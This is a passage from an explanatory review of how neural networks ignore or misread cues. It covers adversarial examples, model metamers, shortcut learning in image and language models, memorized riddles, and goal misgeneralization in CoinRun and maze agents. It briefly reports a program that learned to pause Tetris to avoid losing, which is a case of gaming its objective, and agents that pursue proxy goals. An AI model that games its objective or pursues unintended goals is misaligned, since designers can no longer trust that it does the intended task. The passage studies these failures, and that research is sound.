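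Limits on the total change have the same problem. The researchers replaced the tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry. The distance between the two versions, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, was 23.2. A nearly invisible change to the same photograph had a distance of 24.3. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change up to 24.3 will therefore miss the strawberry, while one with a limit below 23.2 may change its answer after the nearly invisible change.

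Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a better distance measure is hard to construct. Building one that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

They also give a small model of how robust training can favor the wrong rule. In simplified form, each input has two features. The first, x₁, is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. The second, x₂, is 1 or −1 and matches the class in 95% of the dataset, but only about half the time in the wider world, because whoever assembled the dataset left out unusual cases. The standard robustness test counts an input as correct only if the classifier gives the original label after every change of up to ε in each feature:

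| Rule | No changes | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the sign of x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer with the sign of x₂ | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With ε = 0.99, the test can change x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which makes the true class negative. The first rule correctly outputs "negative", but the test counts this as an error because the original label was positive. The second rule still outputs "positive", which is now wrong, and the test counts it as correct. Training for robustness at ε = 0.99 will therefore produce the second rule, which ignores the only feature that determines the true class.

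MNIST has features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues point to one, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count is presumably a weak indicator of whether a digit is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even when every pixel can change by 0.4.

### Attacks on robust classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues tested real classifiers using small changes meant to make people see a different digit. Their program takes a digit and searches the training set for the closest picture of another digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. One version then copies only the groups of pixels that seem to matter, about 26 pixels on average in the successful cases. The other version moves every pixel toward the second picture by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labeled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits.

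People saw a new digit in 21% of the program's pictures at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. For the handmade pictures, the figures were 26% and 88%, so the program missed many possible attacks. For the version that changes only a few pixels, the paper reports that at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 pictures. But it also counts 34 pictures that kept their label and 18 without agreement, which leaves 48, the number in the text of the 2019 paper. The higher figure probably includes pictures where a smaller plurality saw a new digit.

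The researchers then checked how often classifiers agreed with the new human labels:

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, a robust design | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, which also turns pixels black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on attacks up to ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

By the standard test, Binary-ABS has 60% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.4. Against the new human labels, it has 8%.

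These samples are small. The 33% in the middle column is seven pictures out of 21. The comparison also depends on the undefended classifier, and the 2019 paper's baseline scored only 54% on the few-pixel attack and 0% at ε = 0.3, no better than several of the robust models. An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained the same architecture to be robust to larger and larger changes, and its agreement with people fell as the training limit rose. Agreement was already lower than an undefended model's when the limit was under 0.1, which is far too small a change to turn one digit into another in these attacks. The two-feature model doesn't explain this, because in that model the correct rule does better whenever ε is below 0.5.

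A *certified* classifier comes with a mathematical proof that its answer can't change within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues tested one by Zhang and colleagues that guarantees 87% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.4. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 pictures but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade pictures. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, and the answer should change when the digit does.

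Training on rotated and shifted digits brought robust classifiers closer to people's labels, although those trained for large ε still did worse than the undefended model. More recent work defines allowed changes by meaning rather than pixel distance. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies how far an image's color, style, texture or background can vary before the prediction might change. Someone still has to decide which of those variations should not change the answer.

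### Model metamers

The attacks above start from one picture and look for another that shows a different object. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start from random noise instead. They choose a natural picture and a layer of the network, then adjust the noise until it produces nearly the same activations at that layer as the picture does. Later layers then receive nearly the same input, so the network gives both images the same label. The adjusted noise is called a *model metamer*, after a term from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical.

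People sorted the metamers of ten image classifiers into 16 categories. They could often recognize metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy on those from the last layers was near chance (about 6%). Many of those last-layer metamers looked like noise. Results were similar when people had to identify spoken words in the metamers of two speech-recognition networks.

Feather and colleagues tested several explanations. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so labels alone don't explain it. A preference for texture over shape doesn't explain it either, because training on pictures with altered textures didn't help. Adversarial training, in which the network learns to label attacked pictures correctly, made the metamers more recognizable, but never as recognizable as natural pictures.

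That last result can hold even though Tramèr and colleagues found that such training makes excessive invariance worse, because the two tests measure different things. Tramèr and colleagues make small changes to a real digit and check only the final label, while a metamer can differ from the original by any amount as long as the activations match. Even among adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how recognizable its metamers were.

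A metamer that looks like noise is also a weaker kind of failure than a 3 that has become an 8. The classifiers had no way to answer "none of these", so any label they gave to noise would have been wrong. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that people see a different valid class. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since extended the method beyond pictures and sounds to networks that process graphs.

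### Decision rules and goals

A classifier that labels both a 3 and an 8 as "3" is not optimal for the goal of giving the label a person would give. But it is hard to rule out that the mistake is a blunder. Unlike the sphere agent, a classifier only assigns labels, so it can't demonstrate another skill on the same input. Swapped pictures and metamers are also unlike anything in its training.

Attributing a goal to a system should also help us predict something that we couldn't predict from its decision rule alone. If an agent is trying to reach a coin, we can expect it to find another route when the usual one is blocked. A classifier just gives one answer, so saying that it "pursues" bright pixels adds nothing to the rule that it counts them.

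Another reason for caution is that Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognized one network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks did. Metamers that people can't recognize are often unrecognizable to other networks too, including ones trained on the same task. If the task produced the invariance, those networks should share it, so an invariance peculiar to one network more likely comes from its architecture or the accidents of its training.

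An agent can still inherit the problem. If a robot's vision system gives the same output for a 3 and an 8, the robot will treat them alike whatever its goal is.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) applies a similar test to models that score how well a caption matches a picture. Lee keeps the picture fixed and edits the caption in two ways. A paraphrase, such as adding "a photo of", should not change the score. A "flip" replaces one object, color or number with another, such as "dog" with "cat", and should lower the score.

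The *invariance error* is the average size of the change in score after a paraphrase. The *sensitivity gap* is the average drop after a flip, and the *positive rate* is how often the original caption beats the flipped one, with 0.5 as chance. On 40,000 pictures, Lee found a wide split between models in the CLIP family and the SigLIP family, which train with different losses:

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
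|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP2 base (224 pixels) | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base (224 pixels) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |

Both errors are on the same scale, so we can compare them. A flip lowers CLIP's score three times as much as a paraphrase changes it. SigLIP's score changes a lot after a paraphrase and on average rises slightly after a flip, so the model seems both too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to content.

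Lee suggests that the training loss is responsible, because CLIP's loss compares captions with each other while SigLIP's scores each image-caption pair separately. No experiment isolates the loss, however. The test itself may also be faulty, since SigLIP is good at naming objects in pictures and should give a lower score to a caption that wrongly says "cat" instead of "dog". Lee does not report running an ordinary object-naming test through the same code, which would be a useful positive control. The results for the strongest contradictions are also erratic. SigLIP base scored the original caption higher 76% of the time, but SigLIP2 did so only 12% of the time. Some flipped captions may also still be true of the picture, because a program made them by replacing words from short lists.

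Even CLIP was much weaker on numbers than on objects, with a positive rate of 0.665 for numbers and 0.955 for objects. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies counting by editing pictures. In one pair, an ostrich has two legs in the original and three in the edited version, and the model is asked how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, answered correctly for 138 of 197 original pictures but only six edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

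The researchers changed the wording to "Count the legs of this animal" to check whether the model had taken the question to be about ostriches in general. The model kept its answer in 120 of 132 cases. They then trained probes to read the count from the model's activations. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the correct new count a probability above 50%. The correct count was present in those cases but didn't determine the answer. In the other half, the model may have failed to register the extra leg.

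The researchers also ran the model on the original picture while replacing its internal state at one layer with the state from the edited picture. Replacing the state at early and middle layers had little effect. From about layer 27 of 36 onward, it shifted the scores toward the new count, so the new count can influence the answer at that stage. The failure therefore looks like a problem of weighing evidence against a strong expectation, which a model could have without having a different goal.

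A model's internal representation can change even when its answer doesn't, and a test that records only the answer would miss this. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) edited pictures in ways that should not affect the answer, such as shifting them or writing misleading text over them. In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the picture left the representation almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Overlaid text reduced the similarity to 0.866. In some cases the model gave the same answer even though its representation had moved nearly as far as it would for an unrelated picture.

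Zhou and colleagues also blurred pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until no outlines remained. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers never changed. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. The researchers interpret this as models getting credit for answers that don't depend on the blurred detail. But a model that classifies clear pictures accurately and answers "no" whenever a picture is too blurred would give much the same result. Its original "no" answers would never change, and most would be correct because they were based on clear pictures. Blurring removes information without changing the right answer, so it is a weaker test of excessive invariance than adding a leg.

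Larger models do better when an edit changes the answer, at least on charts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, rebuilt published charts as code, changed the underlying data and asked the same questions again. They took the questions a model had answered correctly on the original chart and sorted its new answers into correct updates, *stale* answers that repeat the old one, and new wrong answers. On the hardest of three benchmarks, proprietary models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 updated correctly 57.9% of the time, gave stale answers 9.4% of the time and gave new wrong answers 32.7% of the time. On the easiest, only 0.5% of answers were stale. So these models usually respond to the change, and most of their failures come from misreading the new chart.

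The stale answers may come partly from memory, since the original charts were public. GPT-5.4's explanations scored 89 out of 100 for reusing claims about the original chart when its answer was stale, compared with 59 when it gave a new wrong answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanation fitted the old chart better than the new one. Jiang and colleagues caution that this pattern can't show whether a model remembered the original chart or misread the new one. A redrawn chart often looks much like the original, and the models did worst on questions that depended on judging lines and shapes instead of reading printed text.

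## Networks that learn one cue and ignore a better one

Training data often contain several cues that predict the right answer, and a network may learn only one of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, location or, because the moons are smaller, the number of white pixels. It learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes.

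Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how widely they work. Some rules work only on the training examples, while others also work on new examples from the same source, which is the usual test in machine learning. Shortcut rules and the intended rule both pass this test, but only the intended rule keeps working when conditions change. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high test score which of the two a network has learned. To find out, they need examples in which the cues point to different answers.

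### A digit joined to a vehicle

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind the sphere agent, made such examples in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each picture stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small color photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. The researchers trained four standard image classifiers on 50,000 of these pictures.

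At test time they replaced one half of each picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture, so that this half no longer indicated the class. They measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Network | Original pictures | Vehicle randomized | Digit randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
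| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Randomizing the vehicle left the distribution of their scores essentially unchanged, so it didn't make them less confident. GoogLeNet distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there were no digits, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

Ignoring the vehicle is excessive invariance only if the designers wanted the network to classify vehicles rather than digits. The training data don't show which they wanted, because the digit and the vehicle always corresponded to the same label.

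The digit is also a very good cue, so the networks could ignore the vehicle without doing worse in training. Shah and colleagues made artificial data to find out whether a network would ignore a better cue. Each example is a list of 50 numbers. A single cutoff on the first number gives the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers gives the right class every time, but the class alternates across seven bands of values, so a rule based on one of them needs six cutoffs. The researchers define a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs.

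Networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on the test examples, and randomizing the first number reduced their scores to about 50%. When the researchers removed the first number from the data and trained again, the networks learned the banded cues and scored about 100%. The first number, a less reliable cue, had therefore kept them from learning 49 perfect ones. The original networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a better one.

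Searching through 180 combinations of training settings for each network didn't help. In a similar experiment, combining several networks didn't help either, because they all learned the same cue and made the same mistakes. In another test, a network that already relied entirely on banded cues came to rely partly on a simple cue after the researchers trained it further on data that included one.

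### Why the network stops learning

The previous section explained that a network that already gives the right label a high probability has little to gain from a second cue. The formula for the training updates shows how this stops the learning. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

L = ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the *margin*, the network's score in favor of the correct class. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + e^m), which equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Gradient descent multiplies every update from that example by 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once p reaches 0.99, the updates are 50 times weaker, including those that would have taught the network a cue it hasn't yet learned.

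In an invented example, a classifier has two cues that always agree, and the easy one is three times as strong as the hard one. The margin is m = 3a + b, where a and b are weights that start at zero. Gradient descent raises a at a rate of 3(1 − p) and b at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so the easy cue always supplies nine tenths of the margin. If training stops when the loss reaches 0.01, the threshold Shah and colleagues used, the margin is 4.60, with 4.14 from the easy cue and 0.46 from the hard one. The hard cue alone would have supplied a margin of 2.21 in the same training time.

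When the two cues conflict, the margin is 4.14 − 0.46 = 3.68 in favor of the class the easy cue indicates, and the classifier gives that class a probability of 97.5%. When the easy cue is missing, the classifier gives a probability of only 61% to the class the hard cue indicates.

The name for this effect is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of it for a simplified network with two cues. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the cues, and let z₂\* be how strongly the trained network responds to the second. If the first cue is stronger and the learning of the two is coupled, then

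dz₂\*/d(s₁²) < 0

so making the first cue stronger weakens the response to the second. The paper also gives an example with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift that made a straight line possible, it used only the horizontal one, and training it for longer did not change this.

Starvation explains why a network stops learning, but not why it learns the simple cue first. A theorem by Shah and colleagues helps explain the order. In their setup, the simple cue is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The complex cue is 0 for one class and randomly +1 or −1 for the other. It identifies the class perfectly, but its average is zero in both classes, so early in training the +1 and −1 examples push its weight in opposite directions and their effects cancel out. Every example pushes the simple cue's weight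 in the same direction. After a few steps, that weight is larger than the complex cue's by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

Neither result fully explains why the network ignored the 49 perfect cues. The 5% of examples that broke the simple rule still had a high loss and kept producing strong updates, but those updates mostly led the network to memorize the examples.

A network does learn the harder cue when it can't lower the loss without it. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the digit indicates only a group of classes, and the network needs the photograph to choose within the group. Networks trained on these pictures used both the digit and the photograph. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found, with ten classes, that longer training doesn't help a network learn to use the photograph when the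 digit alone is enough.

Ignoring weaker cues can also be useful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that it may keep a network from learning accidental patterns, as long as the dominant cue stays reliable. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals, the *blocking effect*, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

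### Text classifiers with most of the text missing

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in language tasks. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. The best models that used both sentences scored 89.3%.

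The likely cause is how people made the dataset. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, and some of the words they chose give the label away. The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested.

A *partial-input baseline* like this one proves that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses the shortcut, since the baseline is a separate model that never saw a premise. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

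*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested models trained on complete inputs. Its method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the word that seems least important to the model's answer, as long as that answer stays the same. This left an average of 2.3 words of the question on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a paragraph, and 1.5 words of the hypothesis on SNLI. People could no longer make sense of most of these fragments, and their score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100.

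In one paragraph, the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The model correctly answered "Stanford University" when asked where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. The method deleted "Broncos" first, and the answer stayed the same although the question now fitted either team. But the model had no way to mark the question as unclear, and Stanford was still a reasonable guess. Changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" would be a stronger test because it would change the right answer.

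In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that their models had classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. The models were built on BERT and two similar language models. On five tasks, including judging whether a review is positive and whether two questions ask the same thing, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same. On a sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7%, about chance. The sixth task serves as a positive control, showing that models of this type can detect word order when the task requires it.

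Shuffling doesn't always change the right answer, because a scrambled review that contains "thrilling" is probably still positive. Pham and colleagues therefore also swapped two nouns, which often changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the same five tasks, between 86% and 98% of the answers stayed the same. The researchers did not check which swaps changed the right answer, so some of these answers may still have been correct.

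A better-known figure from this research is less informative. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each example in 100 different ways. For 98.7% of the examples, at least one shuffled version got the correct label. But a model that guessed randomly among the three labels would also score nearly 100%, because it would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

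### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Large language models have seen many well-known puzzles in training, along with their solutions. A model can answer one by recognizing it, which is a shortcut if the designers wanted it to reason. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

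The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models made 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles by looking for a trick that was no longer there. To test whether memorization was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

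These models all answered without an extended reasoning mode and were told to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Models that reason at length first may give quite different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop even without this mode, with 91% accuracy across both versions. The altered riddles also still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests there is something to explain.

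Earlier work found the same pattern. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, the newest from May 2025, on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations written for the study. Some models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variations, often because they repeated the memorized solution. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models recommended switching doors in a version of the Monty Hall problem where switching is wrong.

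How often a model fails depends on how researchers choose the puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed the people altering its puzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models did not. Puzzles selected this way show that the failure exists, but they exaggerate how common it is.

### Irrelevant text that changes the answer

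Language models can also respond to something they should ignore. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how five small open-weight models fill in a missing pronoun. In one sentence, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. The pronoun refers to the mechanic, whose gender is not stated. The researchers then added a preceding sentence in which a pronoun refers to the customer, such as one saying that "her" car would be ready in the morning.

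The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, so changing it is a task-preserving edit. But in most of the models, the customer's pronoun predicted the model's choice better than anything else the researchers measured, including gender stereotypes about the role and the order of the options in the prompt. The models tended to repeat the gender they had just read. The choices of four of the five models had matched cultural stereotypes to some extent without the extra sentence, but most of those correlations disappeared when it was added.

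Simple repetition doesn't explain everything. Kumar and colleagues used a mathematical test that allows for an overall shift toward one pronoun and checks whether any dependence on the context remains. Some dependence remained in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, varying by model.

The task makes this failure easy to produce. The models had to choose a pronoun when neither was wrong, and without real evidence for either, even a weak influence can decide the answer. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might be influenced by the extra sentence too.

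In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four standard tests. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test, but its accuracy on individual questions changed more, in both directions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth, after a correction for random variation, and rose on other questions. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 53.2 points on its own worst-affected tenth. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the problem.

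The same model can be too sensitive to some changes in its input and too invariant to others. A language model might give an altered riddle the memorized answer to the original, and also change a correct answer because meaningless text was added to the question. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the questions that different models got wrong after such text was added, so a shared goal probably doesn't explain the changes.

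### Is a shortcut a wrong goal?

Shortcuts can arise in the same way as misgeneralized goals, when two rules do equally well in training and the system learns the unintended one. Geirhos and colleagues also count some agent failures as shortcuts, such as a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. That case is closer to a misspecified goal, because pausing did satisfy the program's training objective.

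But a shortcut is a way of recognizing a situation, while a goal is what the system tries to achieve in it. Suppose the delivery robot from earlier learned to recognize fragile parcels by their red boxes instead of their labels. If the warehouse switches to brown boxes, the robot will start breaking fragile parcels, even if it values intact goods as its designers do. A robot that values only speed could break just as many parcels while reading every label correctly.

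The dispatcher's radio message would distinguish these two robots. A test like this wouldn't work on the networks trained on digits and vehicles, because they only label pictures.

Language models can take such a test. If a model looks for a trick in the altered cowboy riddle, we can ask it in a separate conversation which day comes three days after Friday. If it answers correctly, it has the knowledge but failed to apply it. *BrainBench* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar error, in which models recommend walking to a nearby car wash even though the car has to be there. The human results are also a reason for caution. People missed about half of the original riddles, often by taking the words too literally, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they had the wrong goal.

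Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a system with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut explains its behavior. The same rule makes sense for goals. The sphere agent had also learned a shortcut, since following its partner was an easy way to get the order right. But it pursued its partner skillfully despite the penalties, which is evidence that it also had a behavioral objective.

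## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right, dodging enemies, saws and lava, to collect a single coin. A program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, giving it a reward of 10 only when it collected the coin, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

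The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and reported exact rates. On 50,000 levels with a moved coin, their agent collected it 59.13% of the time. A moved coin often lies along the agent's path, so these successes don't show that it was looking for the coin. A crude program that picks at random among three rightward moves got the coin on 55.50% of levels. Over so many levels, the agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but the agent may just survive longer, since the crude program doesn't try to dodge anything.

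A better comparison is to test the same agent with the coin hidden. Shah and colleagues did this in their own version of the experiment, and the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they estimated a policy that can't see the coin would, so the coin may have had some influence on that agent.

The original 100,000 training levels varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end, so nothing in training distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and larger fractions helped more. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the test levels.

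### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a randomly generated maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

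In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered, so the agent learned the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

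In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They traced the apparent preference for color to the network receiving each image as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed made different choices.

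They also found a perception problem in the original experiment. Shrinking the image to the agent's resolution erased lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent sometimes couldn't see the line it seemed to be rejecting. After they fixed this, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

An agent's preferences can be consistent even if they are accidents of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. They gave each object one score per agent, and in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. In these mazes, shape affected the agents' choices more than color did. Agents later trained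 on a second goal kept some of their preference for the first.

In Langosco and colleagues' last game, the agent earns a reward only by opening chests, and each chest takes one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

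Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a game where apples give reward, monsters take it away, and shields protect against monsters. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It should have shifted further toward apples once the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

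### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The system must earn a low reward in the new environment, and a goal must explain its behavior there better than a fixed rule does. To check the second condition, they compare two families of explanations for a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions. An *agent* explanation assumes that the system acts, more or less reliably, to maximize some reward function R. A *device* explanation assumes a rule d that turns each observation directly into an action. Each family's likelihood is an average over its members, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

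p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The behavior counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger on average. The same calculation also shows which reward functions fit the behavior best.

They tried this on scripted routes through a grid of 20 × 20 squares. The possible goals were squares to reach, and the devices chose each move from the type of square directly in front of them. The two middle columns give −log p, so a lower number means a better explanation:

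| Route | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random until it meets a familiar path | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The second route is goal misgeneralization because the agent earns little reward, but pursuit of a goal explains its behavior well. The third route also earns little reward, but it is a capability failure because modeling the agent as a device explains its behavior better than modeling it as pursuing a goal.

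The CoinRun agent clearly meets the first condition. Langosco and colleagues did not calculate whether it meets the second, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The result would also depend on which devices they allowed. The device "hold right, and jump when something is in the way" would reproduce much of what the CoinRun agent does. The mouse that heads for the corner is a clearer case of a goal, because every new maze needs a different sequence of turns.

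Shah and colleagues add a third condition, that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They count a system as capable if it can do the task well after a little extra training. An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that CoinRun agents come close to meeting this condition. Their proprietary method, ACE, compares images from training with images from 50 levels where the coin has moved, and proposes two reward functions that both fit the training rewards. In CoinRun, one function in effect rewarded getting the coin, and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end. A person looks at an example of each and picks one. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen reward, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, the new agent got the coin on 71.70% of levels.

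### What the agent pursues instead

When the coin is behind the agent, the agent keeps going right, whereas a policy that pursued the coin would turn back. The formal argument requires this kind of conflict. Armstrong and colleagues show a level where the standard agent has reached the right wall and keeps jumping against it with the coin in view behind it, so it wasn't just finishing the level before going back for the coin.

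The agent's goal could still be to go right, reach the wall or reach the end of the level, since all three lead to the same behavior in ordinary levels. To distinguish the first two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

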